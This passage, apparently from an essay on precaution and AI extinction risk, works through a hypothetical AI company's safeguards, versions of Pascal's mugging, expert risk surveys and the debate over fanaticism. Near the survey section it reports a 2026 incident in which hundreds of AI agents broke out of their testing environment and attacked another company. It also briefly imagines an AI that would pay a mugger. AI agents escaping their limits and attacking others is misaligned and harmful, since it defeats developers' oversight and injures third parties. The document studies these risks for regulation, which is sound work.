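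Stephen Gardiner's version of the principle tries to avoid the contradiction by limiting when it applies. He recommends maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, only when the probabilities are unknown or very insecure, the outcomes are realistic, and the decision-maker cares little about gains above the minimum that the rule guarantees. The options that maximin rejects must also have unacceptable outcomes. Clarke (2009), in *New technologies, common sense and the paradoxical precautionary principle*, agrees that this resolves the contradiction, but argues that it covers far fewer cases than supporters of strong precaution usually have in mind. For instance, if every option the company has could end in extinction, the worst outcomes are equally bad and maximin gives no reason to prefer one option. Gardiner could set some of those outcomes aside as unrealistic,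 but then the choice would depend on the evidence for each pathway.

### Counting only the net change

Measure 2 could produce the contradiction for the company. Longer testing lowers the probability of extinction through the recognised pathway by 10⁻⁸. Suppose the delay also lets a less careful rival release its system first, which raises the probability of extinction through another route by 9 × 10⁻⁹. If the company applies an infinite factor to each route separately, it must test for longer to reduce the risk from its own system, but it must also release without delay to reduce the risk from the rival's, and it cannot do both.

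The obvious solution is to apply the factor only to the overall change in the probability of extinction:

10⁻⁸ − 9 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁹.

The total risk falls, so the company should test for longer. HSE uses a similar rule when a safety measure transfers risk from one group to another. If a fan draws fumes out of a workshop and blows them over the neighbours, the employer subtracts the harm to the neighbours from the benefit to the workers. If the measure creates a different hazard, the employer must control that hazard separately. But if the new risk would be greater than the old one when both are properly controlled, the employer should not introduce the measure.

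Counting the net change removes the contradiction, provided L is finite, but the whole decision then depends on whether a very small difference is positive or negative. If the rival's effect were 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ instead of 9 × 10⁻⁹, an increase of less than a quarter, the net change would be a rise of 10⁻⁹. The company would then have to release without delay and pay whatever that required.

Nobody can estimate such quantities that closely. If each figure might be ten times too high or too low, the true net change could be anything from a fall of about 9.9 × 10⁻⁸ to a rise of about 8.9 × 10⁻⁸. The estimates therefore give almost no indication of whether the net change is a rise or a fall.

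Uncertainty also makes a finite factor harder to apply, but it matters less. With D at 10, measure 2 is compulsory only if it lowers the total risk by at least 5 × 10⁻⁹. The central estimate is 10⁻⁹, which is worth £16m, so the ratio of cost to benefit is 50 and the company may refuse. That estimate could be wrong, but near the 5 × 10⁻⁹ line a small error does little damage, because the cost is close to ten times the benefit on either side. With an infinite factor, the line is at zero. The company must pay any price for the delay if it lowers the total risk at all, and any price to avoid the delay if it raises the risk at all.

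To apply the infinite factor, the company does not need to know the true difference. It needs only a best estimate, which is almost never exactly zero, so the rule does give an instruction. But that instruction could reverse whenever someone revised either figure. The company would also have a strong reason to keep studying the question, since any study that might correct the sign lowers the expected risk. With an infinite factor, every such study is compulsory unless waiting for its results would do more harm, so the company faces the same problem as before, with endless research in place of endless testing.

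### Rendall's answer

Matthew Rendall defends reasoning from small chances of enormous losses against the charges that it is either indeterminate or paralysing. He discusses a dispute over climate change between the economists Martin Weitzman and William Nordhaus. Weitzman argued that a small chance of extreme warming could dominate a cost-benefit analysis, because the loss might be so great that people would give up almost anything to avoid it. Nordhaus replied that anyone who accepted this reasoning would "drown in a sea of anxiety" over endless infinitely bad outcomes. He also warned that the same reasoning could justify preventive wars against barely visible shifts of power in the distant future.

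Rendall agrees that an infinite loss would give no guidance, because cutting emissions and raising them would each have some chance of ending in catastrophe. But he thinks that the destruction of humanity would be an enormous but finite loss, and that this is all Weitzman meant. Probabilities then matter again, and the calculation favours cutting emissions because high emissions are much more likely to lead to permanent ruin.

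Rendall answers the charge of paralysis by arguing that few dangers qualify. Almost any action could conceivably end in disaster, but usually there is no more reason to fear acting than to fear doing nothing. Climate change is different because scientists understand how more greenhouse gas makes the world more dangerous. Thermonuclear war is another such case, but Rendall believes that at present there are not "scores or hundreds" of them. He is, in part, asking for evidence about each danger.

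Rendall then considers a case that his answer does not obviously cover. Television signals might attract visitors from space, who might destroy the Earth or save it from some other threat. The two chances are unlikely to be exactly equal, so even a vague hunch that destruction is slightly more likely is a reason to stop broadcasting. Rendall does not dismiss this reason. He points out that the physicist Arthur Compton reasonably took into account a chance of about three in a million that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. If technology eventually makes such dangers common, Rendall suggests, extreme caution may be the right response, and we should blame the technology rather than the principle.

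Rendall's answer works well for a large but finite loss and a finite factor. Suppose the hunch about television amounts to a 10⁻¹⁵ difference in risk. At the company's valuation, removing that risk is worth £16, and with a factor of 10 the broadcasters need spend no more than £160 on it. Rendall can therefore take the question seriously without requiring them to stop broadcasting. With an infinite factor, the same hunch would require them to stop, whatever the cost. His defence therefore supports a very high valuation of the loss, but not lexical priority. To defend lexical priority, he would need to exclude the hunch altogether, either by demanding better evidence or by ignoring probabilities below a floor.

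### Not building the system

Rendall proposes a general rule against gambling with human survival, arguing that it would produce better results than having officials judge each gamble separately. This suggests another reply to the paralysis objection in the case of the AI company. Not building the system would make all the other measures unnecessary, because the company would have no model weights to protect and nothing to test or withdraw.

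HSE accepts part of the reasoning, since it tells its inspectors that nobody can entirely eliminate the risk from an activity without stopping it. Not building the system also has by far the largest Δp of any measure available to the company. If it removed the whole recognised pathway, Δp would be 1 in 1,000, which is 50,000 times that of measure 3. The benefit would be 0.001 × L, or £16 trillion. Even with a factor of 1, the company would have to give up the project unless doing so cost it more than that. An unlimited factor would only remove that exception, so the company would have to stop however large its loss.

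For the company itself, this does end the list. HSE limits the assessment to risks that duty holders can control, or whose consequences they can mitigate, through the conduct of their undertaking. A company with no AI project would therefore have no further duty under the test to make AI projects safer.

It is less certain that stopping would make the world safer. Suppose a rival might then build a similar system with poorer safeguards and a 1 in 500 chance of causing extinction. If the probability that the rival does so is 40%, stopping lowers the total risk from 0.001 to 0.0008. If it is 80%, stopping raises the total risk to 0.0016. Stopping helps only if that probability is below 50%, and the company could do little more than guess at it. The difference in risk is large enough to matter at any factor, not only an infinite one.

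A ban on all developers would remove the rival from the calculation, if governments could enforce it. But it would also remove any help advanced AI might have given against other extinction risks, such as an engineered pandemic, so the regulator would still have to compare two uncertain effects. If the regulator applied an unlimited factor to every extinction risk, it would also have to act on pandemics, nuclear weapons, asteroids and every remote pathway that anyone had described, even after the ban.

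## Pascal's mugging and claims about remote pathways to extinction

Under an unlimited disproportion factor, anyone who describes a new route to extinction may create a duty to guard against it, even if they are mistaken or lying. Philosophers study this problem through versions of Pascal's mugging.

### Two muggers

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky invented the case in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky 2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. The carets are shorthand for writing very large numbers. 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of powers containing 7.6 trillion threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger. For comparison, the known universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

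Yudkowsky worried about an artificial intelligence that took such threats literally. He imagined one that used a formal version of Occam's razor, in which the probability of a hypothesis halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that expresses it. The stranger's story needs a complicated program, so its probability is minute. But a short program can produce 3^^^^3, so the number of threatened deaths vastly outweighs the improbability. An AI that multiplied the number of deaths by their probability would pay. Yudkowsky was sure that paying was wrong, but admitted that he couldn't satisfactorily explain why.

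In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) retells the story as a dialogue between a mugger and Blaise Pascal. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to come back the next day with 100 livres if Pascal hands over his wallet, which holds 10. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 1,000. The mugger raises the offer to 20,000 livres, but Pascal replies that a payment of that size is much less likely than one of 100, and keeps his wallet.

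The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can provide any finite amount of happy life. Before naming an amount, he asks how likely it is that he has these powers and will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. Only now does the mugger offer 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, so the offer is worth

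10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days,

and he hands the wallet over. Every quantity is finite, so he cannot escape by objecting to the arithmetic of infinity. His mistake, if he made one, was to give a single probability for every promise the mugger might make.

### How the stakes outrun the doubt

Pascal resisted the earlier offer because his confidence fell as the promised sum rose. Whether this defence works in general depends on how fast confidence falls. Let N be the stakes that someone claims, and p(N) the probability the listener gives the claim. The listener pays when p(N) × N is greater than the cost.

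Exaggerating N leaves the product of N and p(N) unchanged if p(N) falls in inverse proportion to N, and reduces it if p(N) falls faster. But suppose the listener's credence falls only tenfold each time the stakes rise a hundredfold. Raising the stakes by a factor of 10²⁰ then lowers the credence by a factor of 10¹⁰, so the product is 10¹⁰ times larger. Whatever the listener is asked to give up, a large enough claim will therefore justify it.

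It is hard to make credence fall as fast as the claimed stakes can rise. A claimant can turn "10³⁰ lives" into "10⁹⁰ lives" by changing one digit. The listener may well become more suspicious, but must find the new claim 10⁶⁰ times less likely to keep the expected number of lives at stake the same. A penalty on extravagant claims could require this, though it would need some justification beyond stopping muggers.

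### Measure 4 and 10³⁰ future lives

The company's fourth measure would spend £1bn on removing a remote pathway with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. Counting only people now alive, the benefit is £16. Now suppose someone tells the regulator that extinction would also prevent 10³⁰ future lives. At £2m each, L becomes £2 × 10³⁶, and the benefit becomes

10⁻¹⁵ × £2 × 10³⁶ = £2 × 10²¹.

This is two trillion times the cost, so the company must adopt measure 4 even if D is 1. It can refuse only if it thinks the pathway much less likely than it does now, and the required level of disbelief depends on the number of lives claimed:

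| Lives at stake | Benefit of measure 4 at 10⁻¹⁵ | Probability below which the company may refuse (D = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | £16 | 6.25 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10³⁰ | £2 × 10²¹ | 5 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| 10⁶⁰ | £2 × 10⁵¹ | 5 × 10⁻⁵⁸ |

The company might accept the pathway but doubt that humanity has 10³⁰ lives ahead of it. Even if the company gives such a future a probability of only one in a billion, measure 4 is still worth £2 trillion.

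However, the claim doesn't move measure 4 ahead of the other safeguards, because extinction would destroy the same future whatever caused it. The benefit of measure 1 rises to £2 × 10²⁸, which is still ten million times the benefit of measure 4. To change the order, the claimant must describe a loss that only the remote pathway would cause, such as the deaths of Yudkowsky's simulated people.

The claimant's task is easier if D has no limit. If D is one hundredth of the number of deaths, as in the illustrative growing factor, 10³⁰ lives would give a D of 10²⁸. The company could then refuse only if it put the pathway's probability below 5 × 10⁻⁵⁶. Under lexical priority, the claimant doesn't need to mention future lives.

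### What a regulator would face

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's story. A friend warns Pascal about a gang that preys on people who maximise expected value and set no upper limit on it. The muggers ask each victim for a probability, then promise enough to make the deal attractive. A regulator would be an even easier target, because it has to explain its decisions. If an AI regulator published the monetary values it assigns to deaths, as HSE does, and set no limit on L, anyone who wanted a rule could work out how large a catastrophe to describe to justify it.

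An established AI company that had already removed the remote pathway might use this against its rivals by asking the regulator to make measure 4 compulsory. That would cost each competitor £1bn and the established company nothing. The company wouldn't have to lie, since the pathway is conceivable and nobody can rule out 10³⁰ future lives. Even if the regulator noticed the motive and treated the pathway as a million times less likely, the benefit would still be £2 × 10¹⁵, or two million times the cost.

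Sincere advocates are harder to deal with, because the regulator has no reason to discount their claims as dishonest. Some may have spent years studying an unlikely danger and know more about it than anyone in the regulator's office. If a hundred of them each described a pathway like the one behind measure 4, with a £1bn remedy, the company would have to spend £100bn to remove a combined risk of 10⁻¹³.

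Another advocate might claim that measure 4 would cause extinction, with the same 10³⁰ lives at stake. Yudkowsky points out that when the stakes are finite, such opposed claims cancel out only if their probabilities match exactly. If the regulator finds the first claim 1% more likely than the second, the net change in risk is about 10⁻¹⁷. That is worth £2 × 10¹⁹, or 20 billion times the cost of the measure. A slight revision to these probabilities could reverse the instruction, as with longer testing and the careless rival.

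Settling on a policy in advance does not help much either. Russell's Pascal considers binding himself to a plan before he meets the next mugger, but by his own values the best plan is to accept. If he allows for errors in his estimates, he refuses some modest offers, but the mugger can overcome this by promising more.

### Mugger and Moonshot

Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, argues that even a fanatic may refuse to pay the mugger. He compares two requests for pocket change. In Mugger, a shifty man promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In Moonshot, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children, and says he will hand it over if Los Angeles has snow at daybreak a week from now. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value. He would refuse the man's offer but accept the warlord's, and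 he thinks many people would do the same.

A rule that ignores all tiny probabilities would reject both offers. Kaczmarek wants a rule that separates them, so he asks how much of our understanding of the world would have to change for each promise to come true. Snow in Los Angeles would require unusual weather, whereas the spell would require us to abandon much of what we believe about nature. Like the snow, ten heads in a row from a fair coin would be improbable but consistent with our understanding of how the world works.

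Kaczmarek's first version of the rule allowed people to ignore any possibility far enough from their best model of the world. This fails when they are undecided between models. Suppose someone has built a device that, when switched on, will destroy the world if one theory of quantum gravity is true and do nothing if its rival is true. The builder gives each theory a 50% chance. Whichever theory is true, the other will look absurd in hindsight, but it would plainly be wrong to switch the device on. He therefore counts a possibility as outlandish only if it depends on models to which the person gives very little combined probability. People may ignore outlandish possibilities, but must weigh all others by their expected value.

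This stops the mugger from raising the stakes indefinitely. Anyone's power is limited within the world as we understand it, so a mugger who keeps promising more must eventually promise something outlandish. Kaczmarek admits that his rule does not prevent all exploitation, since the warlord might be lying about the medicine.

It is less clear that someone who follows the rule is still a fanatic, since they ignore some risks however high the stakes. Kaczmarek can reply that the rule excludes some possibilities, but never because their probability is too small. For example, the fanatic must still take seriously the possibility that a fair coin lands heads a hundred times in a row, which has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

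Whether the company may ignore the remote pathway depends on why its probability is 10⁻¹⁵. If the pathway requires unknown physics, Kaczmarek's rule lets the company ignore it. But it might instead require three independent failures of ordinary equipment, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, which also gives 10⁻¹⁵. Since nothing about such failures is outlandish, the rule would not let the company ignore them, and a large enough estimate of future lives would make measure 4 compulsory.

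The rule also allows people to choose the worse of two bets, as Kaczmarek notes in a footnote. It permits people to ignore outlandish outcomes but does not require it. Someone offered two equally unlikely outlandish bets, one paying twice as much as the other, may therefore ignore the larger prize, count the smaller one and choose the worse bet. A stricter rule requiring people to ignore both prizes would avoid this. Kaczmarek leans towards the permissive version, but a regulator would need the stricter one. Otherwise it could ignore an outlandish pathway when one company described it and impose £1bn of costs when another described the same one.

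### Balfour's pub

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* argues that people who use expected-value reasoning about human extinction can be exploited even without a mugger. His dialogue begins in a pub, where a stranger tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a plague that will wipe out humanity. According to the stranger, the brewery that makes the descendant's beer is also developing the only vaccine but needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill, so buying the stranger a pint will save humanity.

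Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion and, if it is real, gives the story about the brewery a probability of one in a million. The joint probability is one in a quadrillion, the same as for the company's remote pathway. The Earth might support a billion people at a time for another billion years, or about ten quadrillion lives, so a pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early anyway, but this only reduces the expected benefit to a tenth of a life, which is still large relative to the price of a beer.

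The stranger then warns Pascal that he will face the same kind of mugging every waking moment, because any choice might affect humanity's survival. Driving to one shop might lead to a collision with a diplomat who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers that he can invent a similar story about the other shop, whose bright orange packaging might make some future leader more aggressive. The stranger agrees, but points out that the two stories are unlikely to be equally plausible, and with so many lives at stake even the smallest difference outweighs everything else about the choice. Pascal would have to spend his life comparing such stories, and might even have to commit murder if he estimated that it would save more lives in expectation.

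Balfour's dialogue is effective against anyone who acts on every imaginable effect and sets no limit on the value of the future. It is less effective against the gross disproportion test with an ordinary factor. Even if the company counted Balfour's ten quadrillion future lives, measure 4 would save ten lives in expectation, worth £20m at £2m a life. The measure would cost 50 times that, so with a factor of 10 the company could still refuse it. Balfour's argument also starts from a danger that Pascal considers almost certainly imaginary, whereas many researchers think AI is a serious threat.

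### What researchers estimate

The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median estimate was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

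The question covers more than extinction. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (the wording appears in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The median answer was 5%. A researcher who expected AI to take control of the world but leave people alive could give a high figure in either survey.

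Other surveys cover different events. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* mentions an earlier forecasting tournament in which the estimated probability of extinction from AI this century was about 3%. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, defines a catastrophe as AI killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The experts' median probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports on an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which more than four in ten gave an AI catastrophe this century at least a 10% chance.

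These figures are judgements rather than measured frequencies, and they vary with the wording of the question and with who replies. Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted responded. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him as saying that nobody knows how to estimate it.

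Even so, AI Impacts' median is a hundred trillion times the probability of the company's remote pathway. If the median were a hundred times too high, the corrected probability would still match the 1 in 1,000 that the company gives its recognised pathway. At that probability, the expected loss is 8 million people now alive, so the danger would be serious even if we gave no weight to future generations. By Kaczmarek's test, extinction from AI is not outlandish for researchers who think it has a substantial chance of happening.

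NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes a 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke out of their testing environment and attacked another AI company. The incident shows that such systems can act together outside the limits their developers set, which is one step in some pathways to extinction. It doesn't show that they could kill everyone or how likely that is.

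### The size of a risk and the effect of one safeguard

The experts estimated the total risk, but a company deciding whether to adopt a safeguard needs to know how much that safeguard would reduce it. Measure 1 lowers the 1 in 1,000 probability of the recognised pathway by only 10⁻⁸. A critic could accept every survey result and still say that spending £40m on such a small change is giving in to Pascal's mugging.

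A fanciful safeguard can look better when the risk it addresses is more likely. Suppose Balfour's plague had a 10% chance of happening instead of one in a billion, while Pascal still gave the brewery story a chance of one in a million. The pint would then have a 1 in 10 million chance of saving humanity, which is equivalent in expectation to saving 800 people now alive. Similarly, a salesman might tell the company that his £1bn device would completely remove the recognised pathway. If the company gave this claim a one in a million chance of being true, Δp would be 10⁻⁹ and the benefit would be £16m. With a factor of 10 the company could refuse to buy the device, but with an infinite factor it would have to buy it. The regulator therefore needs to examine claims about what a safeguard does as carefully as claims about the danger.

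Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, distinguishes small probabilities from small differences in probability. He gives two examples, shown here with numbers added. In the first, a person chooses between 1 unit of value for certain and a 2 in a million chance of winning 1,000,000 units. In the second, the person already has a 49.9999% chance of winning 1,000,000 units, and chooses between adding 1 unit whatever happens and raising that chance to 50.0001%. In both examples the gamble is better by 1 unit in expectation, but the large prize is improbable only in the first.

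Tarsney thinks that most real choices about extinction resemble the second example. Humanity has a substantial chance of surviving and a substantial chance of dying out, and a safeguard moves a little probability from extinction to survival. He also thinks that anyone who finds the gamble fanatical in the first example will react the same way to the second. If he is right, pointing out that AI risk is large does not remove the discomfort about tiny changes to it. Tarsney also argues that rejecting fanaticism in both kinds of case has serious drawbacks.

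*If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either* (Wiblin, 2012) compares work to prevent extinction with voting, which few people consider irrational even though one vote hardly ever decides an election. Suppose a voter has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding which party governs, and the better party's policies are worth £100 to each of 60 million people. The vote is worth £600 to the country in expectation, which is a good return on an hour's effort.

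Ordinary safety rules also require precautions that will probably make no difference at a particular site. The chemical plant in HSE's example has a 25 in 100,000 chance of exploding during its life. If 10,000 such plants removed that risk, they would prevent 2.5 explosions on average, so a regulator could hope to see a result. By contrast, 10,000 measures like measure 1 would lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 10,000, and the outcome for humanity would almost certainly be the same without them.

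Voting is the closer comparison, because all the votes together decide a single outcome. If the effects of safeguards simply added up, 100,000 measures like measure 1 would remove the whole recognised pathway. They would cost £4 trillion and bring £16 trillion in benefits, counting only people now alive. Each measure would then be a small part of a policy with a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving humanity, and the case for it would not depend on estimates of the distant future.

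This argument does not apply to measure 4, which already removes its entire pathway. To lower the risk by 1 in 1,000 this way, the company would have to find and remove a trillion separate pathways, each with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. At £1bn each, this would cost £10²¹, more than 60 million times the benefit. Only a much larger valuation of the loss could justify it. Tarsney quotes an argument of this kind by Bostrom, who estimated that the future could contain at least 10⁵² lives. Even if that estimate had only a 1% chance of being right, lowering the risk of extinction by 10⁻²⁰ would save 10³⁰ lives in expectation. Like the claim that made measure 4 compulsory, this argument relies on an enormous future to compensate for a negligible change in risk.

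## What it costs to reject fanaticism

Many people find it absurd that 10⁵² possible lives could make up for a change in risk as small as 10⁻²⁰. Anyone who rejects an unlimited factor for that reason must say where larger stakes stop making a difference, and decision theorists have found that every answer conflicts with some principle that seems about as obvious as the rejection.

### Fanaticism about gains and about losses

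In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) defines fanaticism separately for gains and for losses. Let ⟨X, p, Y⟩ be a gamble that yields X with probability p and Y otherwise, and let ≻ mean that a rational person must prefer the option on its left to the one on its right. Let G be any good outcome, B any worse outcome and p any probability above zero.

- Fanaticism about gains: some outcome X is so good that ⟨X, p, B⟩ ≻ G.
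- Fanaticism about losses: some outcome X is so bad that B ≻ ⟨X, p, G⟩.

For the AI company, G is its present position, B is the same position after paying £1bn for a safeguard, and X is the catastrophe the safeguard would prevent. Fanaticism about losses therefore means that, for any cost and any probability, some catastrophe would be bad enough to make the cost worth paying. This is the version that matters for the gross disproportion test, because a safeguard has a definite cost and guards against a loss that will probably never happen.

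The definition of fanaticism does not specify which catastrophes are bad enough. A fanatical regulator who valued extinction at 8 billion lives could still let the company refuse measure 4, which has a benefit of £16, as long as the regulator would forbid the refusal for some larger loss. Lexical priority goes further, because it makes the extinction of people now alive bad enough at every probability.

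Anti-fanaticism about losses is the view that, for some high enough cost and low enough probability, a rational person must run the risk of X, however bad X is. Fanaticism and anti-fanaticism could both be false, because running the risk and avoiding it might both be rational.

Tarsney expects many people to find fanaticism less counterintuitive about losses than about gains. In his example about gains, one option guarantees a very good future for all life on Earth, lasting hundreds of millions of years. The other is a gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of an even better future and immediate annihilation otherwise. Fanaticism requires the gamble if the better future is good enough. A regulator who makes a company pay £1bn to remove a remote danger seems merely overcautious, like someone who buys too much insurance. But this contrast comes largely from the size of the sacrifice. Fanaticism about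 losses would also require a society to accept certain ruin to avoid a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of something sufficiently worse. Tarsney's formal arguments apply equally to gains and losses.

### Two thousand small steps

The simplest argument for fanaticism uses a series of steps that each look reasonable. Suppose an explosion will certainly kill 150 people unless a company spends £300m, and the regulator requires the company to pay. Suppose instead that the explosion has a probability of 0.99 and would kill 1,500 people. The regulator would surely still require the £300m, because the loss is ten times as large and only slightly less likely. At each further step, the number of deaths rises tenfold and the probability falls by 1% of its previous value.

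| Step | Probability | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 150 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1,500 |
| 2 | 0.9801 | 15,000 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰² |
| 1,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10¹⁰⁰² |
| 2,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.5 × 10²⁰⁰² |
| 3,437 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10³⁴³⁹ |

After 2,000 steps, the regulator must make the company pay £300m to remove a danger with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. After 3,437 steps, the danger is as improbable as the remote pathway behind measure 4. Philosophers call this a spectrum argument. It assumes that a large enough increase in a loss can always make up for a 1% fall in its probability. It also assumes transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

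A regulator who counts only people now alive can stop early. With tenfold increases, the eighth step requires 15 billion deaths, which is more than the number of people alive. Even if the death toll rises just fast enough to keep the expected number of deaths at 150, it passes 8 billion after about 1,770 steps, when the probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Going further requires losses beyond the death of everyone now alive, such as the loss of future generations.

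Beckstead and Thomas (2023) tell a similar deathbed story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and makes the ticket only 0.1% less likely to work. After an hour and 50,000 exchanges, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

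Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive, all of which are unattractive. A reckless theory, their term for something very close to a fanatical one, ranks the last ticket above the first. A timid theory allows the person to refuse one of the exchanges. A non-transitive theory counts every exchange as an improvement, although the last ticket is no better than the first.

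They call a theory timid if, however small a fall in probability must be to count as slight, there is some payoff and some slight fall in its probability that no increase in the payoff would make up for. A regulator who was timid about losses would require £300m at one row of the table but less at the next, however many people might die. Beckstead and Thomas find this especially implausible because it favours risk-taking when the outcomes are very bad. The regulator would accept a chance of something enormously worse to make a disaster very slightly less likely.

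### What timid theories must deny

Beckstead and Thomas use a raffle to answer a timid regulator who might defend the refusal by saying that even a 1% fall in the chance of a great benefit is serious. If the golden ticket comes up, which has a probability of 0.1, a machine saves 1,000 lives. Suppose that, under a timid theory, saving any number of lives with probability 0.099 would be no better. A modified machine saves 10,000 lives if the ticket comes up, except that 1% of the time it fails and saves only 999. This is surely better, since at worst the machine saves one life fewer. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and subtracts one from the smaller. After 1,000 changes, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives with probability 0.099 and otherwise saves nobody. If each change was an improvement, the final machine is better than the first, which contradicts the timid theory.

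Wilkinson (2020) lists further problems with rejecting fanaticism in *In defense of fanaticism* and finds fanaticism highly plausible by comparison. In his main example, $2,000 for charity could either buy bednets that would certainly prevent one death from malaria or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Many people would choose the bednets. Wilkinson argues that a theory that still recommends them when the number of future lives is finite, however large, will have other problems.

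A theory that rejects fanaticism may rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently. For instance, it might prefer a one in ten chance of saving 20 people to saving one person for certain, but reverse that preference when both numbers of people are multiplied by a billion. If it avoids this inconsistency, it must be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, a decision-maker would then sometimes need arbitrarily precise probabilities to know which option was best. Lexical priority has the same defect, since it ranks safeguards by differences in Δp that nobody can measure. A regulator who rejected fanaticism to avoid lexical priority might therefore be no better off.

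Wilkinson also argues that theories which reject fanaticism make today's decisions depend on distant events that nobody can affect, such as those in ancient Egypt. Suppose a regulator sets a limit on how bad the whole history of the world can count as being. If the ancient Egyptians suffered terribly, history is already closer to the limit, so a new catastrophe adds less to the total. The regulator might then need to know how much the ancient Egyptians suffered before deciding whether the company must adopt measure 4.

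Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid theory has a version of this problem, provided the goods can exist far away without losing their value. Suppose that, on a timid theory, creating n good lives with probability p + q is at least as good as creating n + N lives with probability p, although N is a trillion times n and q is less than a trillionth of p. Now suppose that n of these lives are in another galaxy, where they will exist with probability p whatever we do. We can only choose between adding n lives with probability q and adding N lives with probability p. The second option adds a trillion times as many lives and is more than a trillion times as likely to succeed, yet it is not better according to the theory.

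Many people still find fanaticism absurd, but Wilkinson doubts that their intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. He cites research in which jurors were equally likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000,000. In other research, people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. These findings give us reason to distrust a feeling that the remote pathway is too improbable to matter, but they do not show that the company should spend £1bn on it. The spectrum argument also relies on intuition, since we accept it only if each step seems reasonable to us.

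### The paradoxes of fanaticism

Fanatics also face paradoxes, which derive from the St Petersburg lottery. In this game, someone tosses a coin until it lands tails, and the prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected prize. The expected prize is therefore infinite, although every actual prize is finite.

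Fanaticism produces similar gambles without any assumption about expected value. If fanaticism about losses is true, then for any loss x₀ there is a loss x₁ so bad that a ½ chance of it is worse than x₀ for certain, a loss x₂ so bad that a ¼ chance of it is worse than x₁ for certain, and so on. A gamble could then yield x₁ with probability ½, x₂ with probability ¼, and each later loss with half the probability of the one before. This gamble is at least as bad as a ¼ chance of x₂ alone, which is worse than x₁ for certain. The same reasoning applies to every loss in the series, so the gamble is worse than each of its possible results, and a fanatical regulator would choose any one of those losses for certain over the gamble.

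Tarsney uses an example about gains to show how such preferences could lead someone to choose badly. Suppose a blue coin decides the prizes in two lotteries, and the first always pays more than the second. Anyone who chooses the first will see its result and can then exchange the prize for a ticket in a third lottery. A green coin decides the third lottery's prizes, which are lower than the second's. A fanatic prefers the third lottery to any single prize, so she knows she will make the exchange whatever the blue coin shows. She therefore chooses the second lottery at the start, although she would certainly have done better by choosing the first and keeping the prize.

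This argument requires an endless series of ever larger outcomes. No company will face such a series in a single decision, but a regulator who sets no limit on possible losses cannot easily rule it out. Tarsney thinks the fanatic's best reply is that nobody can be completely safe from the kind of failure the argument describes in infinite cases.

A finite but unlimited valuation does not keep infinite losses out of the calculation. Beckstead and Thomas argue that someone who is fanatical about finite payoffs must also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite payoff for certain. For such a person, a tiny chance of a long enough life is better than 100 years for certain, and the same chance of living for ever is better still. Similarly, a regulator who is fanatical about losses must be willing to pay any finite sum to remove a remote pathway to infinite suffering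 that someone describes.

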